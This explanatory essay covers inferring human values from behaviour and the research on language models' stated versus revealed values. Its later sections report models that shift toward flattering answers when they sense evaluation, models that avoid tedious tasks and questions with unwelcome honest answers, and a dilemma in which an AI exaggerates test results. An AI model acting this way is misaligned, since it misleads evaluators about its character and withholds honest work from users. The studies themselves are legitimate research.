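It might seem that more observation would show which assumption is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone cannot do this. They imagine a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe. It must explain this behaviour with a reward function *R*, which describes what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. A pair fits the behaviour *π*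 if

*p*(*R*) = *π*

Any behaviour is compatible with any set of values, because one can always define a planner (a rule for turning values into actions) that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values.

Suppose a customer always returns large overpayments and always keeps small ones. All of these accounts fit him perfectly:

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Sensibly, but he can't be bothered to go back for small sums |
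| Nothing | He returns large sums and keeps small ones regardless of what he values |
| Returning large sums and keeping small ones | He always picks what he values most |
| Keeping large sums and returning small ones | He always picks what he values least |
| Dishonesty | He gets his own aims backwards, and so acts just like the honest but lazy man |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle accounts degenerate. They fit the behaviour but explain nothing about it.

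When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to work out the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, since each needs only that description and a little extra code. One such pair, for example, combines a description of how a man acts with a reward function that is always zero, which means he values nothing.

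A sensible account of a person's values and failings is probably much more complex than a degenerate one. Irrelevant numbers, for example, can affect how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's failings would have to include the size of many such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann give this argument for the claim, which they conjecture but do not prove.

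Their argument about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite. (These results assume a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can.)

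Nobody would believe that a customer always picks what he values least, but we rule this out with assumptions about what reasonable people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and see their result as a case of the is–ought problem. Designers who accept Kim and colleagues' argument already need a moral premise to treat people's values as a standard, and on this view they need a further premise to find out what those values are.

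Fairly weak assumptions rule out the strangest accounts of the customer's behaviour. If people care about something and do better than chance at getting it, the customer isn't indifferent to everything or perfectly self-defeating. But these assumptions don't show whether the customer prefers the money, or prefers honesty but gives in to temptation. Both accounts are sensible and fit the till record equally well. For an engineer, choosing between them is a more serious problem than ruling out the strange ones.

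Information about how a person reached a decision might help a learner tell values from failings. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The same action could come from either line of reasoning. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her reasoning in the code, if its labels meant what they seemed to mean. With a human Alice, they would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

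### Assumptions from psychology

Evans and colleagues take their assumptions from research on human error. One such error is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that. In one version of the model, a reward that arrives after *d* days is worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. If both payments were 30 days later, they would feel like $3.23 and $3.44, and the same person would prefer to wait for the $110.

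People sometimes make plans that they abandon when tempted. Evans and colleagues imagine Alice walking to a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. Another branch of the same chain was closer to where she started, so she would probably have gone there if she had wanted doughnuts from the beginning. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

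The researchers' program models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and how reliably they choose. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to find which are most probable. It infers from Alice's walk that she either chooses very erratically or failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must prefer the café, but not by much, since she gave in.

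Varied observations can help a learner tell values from failings once it has some assumptions about error. A learner can't tell from a visit to a doughnut shop alone whether someone loves doughnuts or had a moment of weakness, but the route they take to reach the shop or avoid it can help it tell which.

Evans and colleagues also tested the program on a person who ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

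The program and the people agreed, but neither was confident, and the margin of error on the 54% includes an even split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do, not that the interpretation is correct. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human opinion.

Researchers have continued with this approach. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which studies how people weigh their own interests against other people's in economic games, claims that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the paper assumes a model of how people choose. It describes that model as the simplest version of a more general idea, which could extend to richer models of people's reasoning.

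Similar problems affect the ratings used to train language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes that raters have true preferences, which their ratings may obscure when a bias is likely. In the standard choice model, an engineer could lower *β* for suspect ratings so they count for less. That would limit the damage from careless answers but wouldn't correct a consistent bias, because no positive *β* can turn a negative difference in value into a positive one.

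### Learning the errors from data

Engineers could try to build a system that learns people's biases, instead of choosing a list of biases for it to assume. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, but a system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

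Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers still needed some assumptions. They supposed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version of their method also learned from tasks where the person's goals were given. Another started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

Researchers tested the methods on simulated people moving through small mazes in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. The 12 kinds of simulated people included ones who were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. After each method had inferred a person's goals, the researchers measured how well perfect pursuit of the inferred goals would serve the person's real ones.

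| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, with goals known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a nearly rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases, with neither form of help | 2.6% |

The program in the last row was nevertheless good at predicting behaviour. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the program predicted 72% of the person's moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the program that started from a nearly rational planner. Its combination of goals and planning fitted the behaviour well, but the goals were almost entirely wrong, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. More recently, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a component which predicts people's comparisons well may not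 correspond to a stable value, and recommends checking any interpretation of such a component with people.

All the methods in the table used a neural network that could only approximate good planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with exact calculations and assumed rationality, they recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% of the reward from the six kinds of people who didn't act randomly. That was better than learning the biases, even though five of the six were biased. But exact calculations did very badly with some of the people who acted partly at random, recovering only 8.7% in one case. Better networks might make learning biases more worthwhile, but none of these tests involved real people.

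In the shop, an engineer could first watch customers play a game in which they plainly want to win as much money as possible, learn what errors they make, and then use this to interpret what they do with excess change. This would work only if people made the same errors in both settings. Shah and colleagues call that assumption strong, because people probably have different biases for different tasks. A game with no opportunity to cheat would also reveal little about how customers respond to the temptation to keep someone else's money.

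### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the result. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gave both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The pessimistic result concerns continuous actions, such as steering. The researchers proved that for any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose real goals are very different from the inferred ones. The proof depends on a contrived person who departs from the model at precisely the actions the learner happened to observe. The researchers think such cases are unlikely in practice.

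For their optimistic result, they assume that behaviour responds smoothly to values. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The average squared error in the inferred values is then at most

2*D*/*c*

where *D* measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions, and *c* is larger when behaviour reveals more about values. An engineer who halves the error in the model therefore halves this limit. The smoothness condition often seems reasonable, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

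The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Its estimates improved steadily as the researchers changed its model of the player from a nearly perfect pilot to one who flew like the real players.

The researchers could check those estimates because they knew where the pad was, but nobody has a similar way to check what a customer values. According to the optimistic result, a nearly correct model of people gives nearly correct values, but behaviour alone may not show whether the model is nearly correct. For example, in the shop, the models with and without temptation both reproduce the 30% exactly.

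Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes the common models can tolerate. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong *β* and still rank every course of action correctly. It can also identify the best act when the exact probabilities are wrong, as long as people choose that act more often than any other. Tempted customers don't meet this condition, because 70% of them choose the act that is worse by their own values.

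None of the common models is guaranteed to give the right answer if the engineer is wrong about how much people discount the future. Suppose the shop's trust is worth 4 to a customer, but the benefit comes two weeks later and he halves the value of anything for each week of delay. The trust counts for only 1 when he decides, so he may give it up for an immediate gain worth 2. A learner that assumes he discounts by only 10% a week would conclude that the trust is worth about 1.2 to him and that he values the gain more. Skalse and Abate note that a nearly correct discount rate would presumably give nearly correct rankings, but they hadn't yet analysed this.

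Skalse and Abate were less reassuring in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred values. They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two sets of values can be numerically close but imply opposite actions.

For example, suppose returning the money is really worth 0.1 more than keeping it, and the engineer overlooks a temptation of 0.2 to keep it. The model predicts that 52.5% of customers will return the money, but only 47.5% do, so the learner infers −0.1 instead of +0.1. This error is small by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's, which ignores the overall size of the values and compares the rankings they produce.

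If customers really are almost indifferent, the wrong choice matters little to them, which supports the more lenient measure. But the learner can't be sure they are, because choices depend only on *β* multiplied by the difference in value. A weak preference that people follow fairly reliably looks the same as a strong one that they follow erratically. The stricter measure therefore seems safer for moral decisions.

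### Changing the situation

An engineer will learn more by changing the situation than by only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on biases in how people learn from feedback, notes that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. An observer can't tell the two apart just by watching, so the paper turns to intervention.

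In the shop, cashiers could mention the excess change to some customers. If many more of these customers returned it, inattention would explain a large part of the 70. The shop could also let customers decide the next morning, when the sight of the money is less tempting.

If customers behave better after waiting until the next morning, someone has to decide which choice reflects their values. An economics paper, *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), suggests that this depends on why their preferences changed. The original preferences seem the right ones to use if someone gave in to temptation, but the new ones seem right if the person has become ill or had a child. An experiment can show that a delay changes people's choices, but anyone who calls the earlier choice a temptation has already judged which preference deserves more weight.

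Treating a value as a failing can also do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that served people's inferred preferences as well as possible would take control away from irrational people. If it wrongly concluded that a customer spends money on his friends out of weakness, it might stop him.

### Self-reports as a second source

Conduct alone leaves several explanations open, so it is natural to consider what people say as well. In a robotics version of this approach, Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations of a task with people's stated preferences (cited in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, 2023).

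Self-reports are less helpful than stated preferences because they are claims about conduct. Even if a researcher could correct the reported 60% to the true 30%, she would learn only what customers did, not whether they were tempted.

Reports could add something if the values that people fail to act on still influence what they claim. Suppose, generously, that both sources are distorted readings of the same value. Let *v* be how much more customers value returning the money than keeping it, *t* the temptation to keep it, and *d* the pull towards a flattering answer. With *β* = 1, the two sources give

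*v* − *t* = −0.85 (conduct)

*v* + *d* = +0.41 (self-reports)

Subtracting one from the other shows that *t* + *d* is about 1.25, but not how much of this is temptation and how much is vanity. If the reports are undistorted, customers value returning the money 0.41 more than keeping it, and a temptation of about 1.25 explains their conduct. If there is no temptation, they value keeping it 0.85 more than returning it, and vanity of about 1.25 explains their reports. If neither distortion is negative, the second source narrows *v* to between −0.85 and +0.41, which leaves open whether customers value honesty more than the money.

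The researcher can solve the sum if she knows the size of one distortion. If earlier research had shown that vanity adds 0.2 to such reports, *v* would be +0.21 and the temptation 1.05. To measure vanity's effect, however, she would need a case where she already knew what people valued. Comparing reports with records would show how far people misreport their conduct, which is a different quantity.

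Even when the sizes of the two distortions are unknown, a second source can help to compare people, provided that the distortions are unrelated to each other and to people's values. Customers who both act and report more honestly than others would then tend to value honesty more. How much customers value honesty on average would remain uncertain, because temptation could make everyone act less honestly and vanity could inflate everyone's reports.

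The wish to look good can distort both what people do and what they say they did, so the two distortions are probably related. A regular customer may return extra change to look good to a cashier who knows him, and then tell an interviewer about it to look good to her too. Because his conduct and his report agree, a learner would take them as strong evidence that he values honesty. An assistant that relied on this conclusion when shopping for him anonymously online would be more honest than he wants to be.

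Distortions can also make people's reports differ from their conduct. Carlson and colleagues found flattering memory errors mainly in people who had fallen short of their own standard. The errors in their reports therefore depended on the failings in their conduct, and a learner would need to rule out such a link before treating the two as independent.

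## What training does to human data

Vanity, forgetting and temptation distort what people say and do before any developer records it. Turning those records into a trained model can add further distortion. People may act differently because they know an AI will learn from them, and labellers' answers depend on exactly what the developer asks.

### People who know they are teaching

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers below about 30% of the total.

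Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used this game in five studies. Participants received offers from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These participants gave up money to reject unfair offers more often than the others did, whether or not they stood to benefit from a fairer AI. They continued to reject more unfair offers when they played again, even though the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train anything.

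An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments. In the first, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Those who expected to face the AI they had trained rejected more of the $1 to $3 offers than the control group did, but not more of the higher offers. The second experiment added a group whose AI would deal only with other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who were training an AI for themselves, so the prospect of better offers later doesn't explain the extra rejections.

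Rejecting unfair offers cost these participants very little. The researchers paid each participant 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if a rejection cost a day's wages.

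The training and control groups also differed in more than what they knew. People who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder, and the control group did not. The picture might have made people feel watched and so behave more fairly.

### Whether teaching spoils the data

Whether this change in behaviour corrupts the data depends on what the developer wants to learn. It does if the aim is to predict ordinary bargaining, because the system will predict that people refuse offers they would normally take. In the shop example, suppose customers see a notice that an AI is learning from them, and the share who return excess change rises from 30% to 50%. Under the standard choice model from the previous section, a system that did not account for the notice would infer that customers value returning and keeping the money equally, when their usual behaviour implies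 that they value returning it less.

A developer who wants an AI to learn people's moral judgements might prefer the data from people who know they are training it. A responder who rejects a $2 offer while training an AI is also helping to decide how the AI will treat others, so he may act on what he thinks is fair instead of on habit.

A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), casts some doubt on the idea that people think harder when they teach. In three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. Some would later make offers to the AI themselves. These participants could earn more by accepting low offers, since they would get the money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on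 intuition than deliberation when they train an AI.

The same choices could also come from careful thought, since someone who had concluded that nobody should accept an unfair split would give up the money too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know more than the choices, such as people's reasons or how long they took to decide. According to WashU's press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask participants in the five studies about their motives. Kool suggests there that people may not have felt a strong duty to improve the AI and "could just be taking the easy way out".

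People who teach an AI don't always teach it to be fair. Some of the Twitter users who wrote racist messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay meant to change how it behaved. People who do want an AI to be fair can disagree about what fairness requires, which is less obvious when allocating kidneys than when dividing $10.

The effect is harder to correct because the change in behaviour lasts. If teaching an AI has changed people's habits, an engineer who measures the effect by watching the same people again when no AI is learning from them will underestimate it. It would be safer to compare them with people who have never trained an AI.

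### What the developer asks labellers

Many systems learn from labels that people attach to images or text. A factual label records whether a feature is present, such as obscene language in a post. A normative label records whether the item breaks a rule, such as a website's policy on language. Developers often use factual labels to train a system that judges violations, because they assume that someone who knows the facts can apply the rule.

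In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that asking people whether something has certain features produces different labels from asking them whether it breaks a rule. According to an MIT News article, *Study* by Zewe, they built four datasets, each with its own rule. One used photographs of dogs and a rule banning aggressive breeds from a block of flats. Some labellers saw only the photographs and said whether each of three features was present, such as an aggressive appearance. The researchers used these answers to work out whether the dog broke the rule. Other labellers read the rule first and said directly whether the dog broke it.

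The factual labels produced more violations in every dataset. The average difference between the two kinds of label ranged from 8% for images that might break a dress code to 20% for the dogs.

Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test why. They suggest that people may think about rules differently from facts, and are generally more lenient when they judge. In the shop, 70 out of 100 customers left with too much money, and a factual labeller might record this from the camera footage. If 50 of the 70 never noticed the mistake, a labeller asked whether customers had broken a rule against keeping excess change might count only the other 20.

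Some of the difference could also be arithmetic. Suppose a developer counts a violation whenever a labeller ticks at least one of three features, and labellers tick each one by mistake 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about 14% (1 − 0.95³) of harmless items will count as violations. If labellers instead answered a single question about the rule, with the same error rate, only 5% would.

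The researchers used one of the datasets to train two models, one on each kind of label. The model trained on factual labels predicted violations where people saw none more often than the other model did. It was even less accurate on items that labellers disagreed about. Balagopalan and colleagues report that the choice of label can affect a model's performance more than the size of the dataset.

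In Zewe's article, the researchers warn that a system trained on factual labels might recommend higher bail or longer sentences than a human judge would. They were extrapolating, because they studied neither judges nor defendants. They wanted to repeat the study with experts such as lawyers and doctors. As one remedy, they propose training a factual model further on a small number of normative labels. This would be much cheaper than relabelling everything, but they had not yet tried it.

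People who prefer to learn from conduct face this problem too, because a record of conduct contains only facts. A till record shows which customers kept the money but not which of them had an excuse, so a system that used it to decide who had done wrong would judge customers more harshly than most people would.

That doesn't make the lenient judgement correct. Balagopalan and colleagues measured how well a model reproduces human judgement. A labeller may excuse a customer because the customer never noticed the mistake or because he looks respectable, and a model trained on normative labels would learn both kinds of leniency.

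### Flattering answers from language models

Language models first learn from text that mostly records what people say. The training data may include a customer's online post about returning excess change, but it usually has no record of a customer who quietly keeps the money. Fine-tuning then turns the model into an assistant by training it on example answers and people's ratings.

Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that the resulting models give socially desirable answers to surveys. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* summarises this research as finding that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 shifted their answers towards admired traits when there were signs that they were being evaluated. The bias was stronger in the models that were more recent at the time.

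Newer models also describe themselves in flattering terms. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave three OpenAI models a standard personality questionnaire 20 times each and compared their average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with people's.

| Trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 |
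| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 |

GPT-5 scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the human average for conscientiousness and about 1.1 below it for neuroticism. On every trait except extraversion, its score differs from the human average in the direction most people would find flattering.

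These scores don't prove that the models misdescribe themselves. A chatbot that works through every task without complaint might deserve a high score for conscientiousness. The questionnaire answers couldn't be checked against a record of what the models did, the way a professor's claim to answer every email can be checked against his replies. The shift that Salecha and colleagues found is better evidence of bias, because a model's character presumably doesn't change when a questionnaire looks more like a test.

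Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show a stronger omission bias than people in moral dilemmas. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the extra bias probably comes from fine-tuning the models to be chatbots, not from the text they first learned from.

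If that is right, a model's moral answers are a poor guide to the human data it was trained on, because later training has moved those answers away from what people say. The flattering survey answers could come from either stage of training, since people's writing is full of flattering self-descriptions and raters may also prefer an assistant that sounds calm and conscientious.

### What models say they value and what they choose

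Several researchers have tested whether language models, like people, state one set of values and choose by another. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. To find a model's stated values, they showed it two of these values at a time and asked questions such as "Which is more important to uphold?"

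To find the values behind a model's choices, researchers used AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas written by another AI model. In one, an AI discovers that a second AI has been exaggerating its test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping dying patients. Each option supports certain values. If the model chooses to report the truth, truthfulness wins against the values that staying silent would support. The values that win most often rank highest.

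Chiu and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values, then

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The correlation between stated values and choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the values these models stated did not predict their choices. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but it ranked first in their choices. That one disagreement lowers each correlation by about 0.25 (6 × 13² / 4,080).

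The negative signs are little evidence that these models' choices reverse their stated rankings. With only 16 values, a correlation has to be about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the results suggest that the two rankings are unrelated.

The choices were also hypothetical. Many of the dilemmas end with a question about what the model would do, and a person's answer to such a question would only predict their behaviour. However, Chiu and colleagues found that the models ranked values more consistently across different kinds of dilemma than across different wordings of the direct question, so the answers to the dilemmas at least form a pattern.

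### How the question changes the gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 24 models and found that the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers the models are allowed to give. Chiu and colleagues had made models choose one value or the other. Mahajan and colleagues also allowed "equal preference" and "depends", and excluded these neutral answers when ranking the values.

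| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between stated values and choices |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely between models |
| Only when stating values | Much higher, for example rising from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Both when stating values and in dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

Models may often have no firm preference between two values, which would explain the improvement in the second row. A model that must choose between creativity and adaptability will name one, but its answer may depend on the wording or the order of the options. Excluding these weak answers leaves the strong ones, which better predict the model's choices. Models gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the direct questions, and some gave only neutral answers.

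When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many models chose them so often that few decisions were left to rank. The low correlations in the last row may therefore reflect a lack of data more than inconsistency. People also waver when a decision feels close, as the repeated kidney surveys showed, and a survey that forces them to choose hides this in the same way.

Under the arrangement in the second row, more capable models tended to have higher correlations, though only 16 models had the necessary capability scores. Telling a model to follow its own stated ranking didn't reliably help, and it made the match worse for many models, including every Claude model tested. If forgetting one's principles were the only cause of a gap between statements and choices, a reminder should have reduced it.

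Small changes to a scenario can also reverse a model's choice. *Alignment Revisited* tested models with 23 general questions and several concrete versions of each. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and in the concrete versions the model controlled a car that would kill one or two people if it swerved. But some of the pairs compare a choice with a belief about how people behave, rather than with a principle. One general question asks whether people care more about looks or money when choosing a partner, and the concrete version has the model play someone choosing between two partners. A model could say that most people care more about looks and still pick the richer partner without contradicting itself.

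### Giving models something to do

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that such tests don't reveal preferences, because the models face no consequences. They gave 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, a choice between two tasks and then made them do the one they picked. This is closer to how economists study people, although having to write a longer answer may not matter to a model the way losing money matters to a person.

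When tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, the models tended to choose shorter versions. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These questions scored 310 points lower on the scale used to rank them, which corresponds to being chosen about 14% of the time. A survey of stated values could easily miss this habit, since a model can avoid unwelcome truths without saying anything false.

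Wang and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2026) that compared models' stated values with their behaviour. The stated values were almost identical across models, far more alike than people's are, but the models' behaviour often differed considerably from them. Wang and colleagues did not ask models about their values, so their own study doesn't measure this difference.

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as travel agents. A user asked for an exciting experience without mentioning animals, and the model could book either something that exploited them, such as a bullfight, or an alternative, such as a flamenco show. Picking at random would have avoided the exploitative options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so less often, with GPT-5.5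 at 19%.

The researchers wrote the exploitative option to be the closest match to the user's request, so a model trying only to please the user would choose it, and the choice doesn't show that the model prefers bullfights. When the instructions said that the model worked for a travel company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" involved, the rate rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues did not ask the models for their views on animals in this test either, but the results show how much an agent's choices depend on whose values it has been told to serve. This complication doesn't arise for a customer handling his own change.

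### Whether models inherit the gap from people

None of these studies shows that models inherit the gap between words and choices from people. *Alignment Revisited* predicts that models will show this gap because they learn from text full of human inconsistency, but it measures only the gap, not its cause.

The travel experiment comes closest to linking models' choices with human writing. Models were more likely to avoid an activity if its effects on animals had received more attention in news articles, web searches and Wikipedia (a correlation of 0.58 across 13 scenarios). They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. This suggests that models learn people's concerns from text, though Brazilek and colleagues could not examine the training data. The experiment doesn't show that models also pick up people's failure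 to act on those concerns.

Other evidence suggests that models do not simply inherit these patterns from people. People usually claim to behave better than they do, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked privacy low and then protected it. Wang and colleagues think that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences they found. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoid it. If fine-tuning amplifies omission bias, it could also change models' stated values without changing their choices to match, or the reverse.

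A direct test would compare two models that differed only in their training text. One would learn from accounts of people living up to their stated values, and the other from accounts of people falling short. If only the second model's choices departed from its stated values, that would be good evidence that it had inherited the inconsistency from its training text. Researchers would also have to repeat the test after fine-tuning, which might remove the difference.

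### Simulating individuals

Some researchers use language models to simulate particular people. They give a model an interview with someone, or that person's survey answers, and have it predict how the person would answer further questions. They usually test whether the predictions match the person's own answers, so a simulation can score well by reproducing a flattering account.

Suppose a simulation correctly predicted what all 100 customers in the shop example reported, including the 60 who said they had returned the money. Only 30 had returned it, so even if all 30 said so truthfully, the other 30 reports of returning it were false. The simulation would then be 100% accurate about what customers said but only 70% accurate about what they did.

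Adjusting a simulation's score for people's inconsistency doesn't correct for misreporting. Because people change their answers from day to day, a researcher might divide the simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If a woman gives the same answer 80% of the time and the simulation matches her 68% of the time, its adjusted score is 85%. But a customer who exaggerates his honesty in the same way every time is perfectly consistent, so the simulation still scores higher for reproducing his exaggeration.

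Simulations of whole populations are often tested with questionnaires too. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* compares simulated people's answers to a personality questionnaire with those of real people. It notes that earlier attempts to replace human participants with language models had mixed results. Even a perfect match would show only that the simulated people describe themselves the way real people do.

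Researchers can instead test simulations against people's choices, as Ellis and Huang did with their lottery agents. *General Social Agents* (2025) used six games in which one person chooses between two ways of splitting money with another. People were fairly evenly divided between the two options, but a language model without special instructions strongly favoured the same option in nearly every game. The researchers then adjusted the simulated players to fit the human choices by varying the weight given to efficiency, the player's own gain and inequality. This required a record of what real people had chosen.
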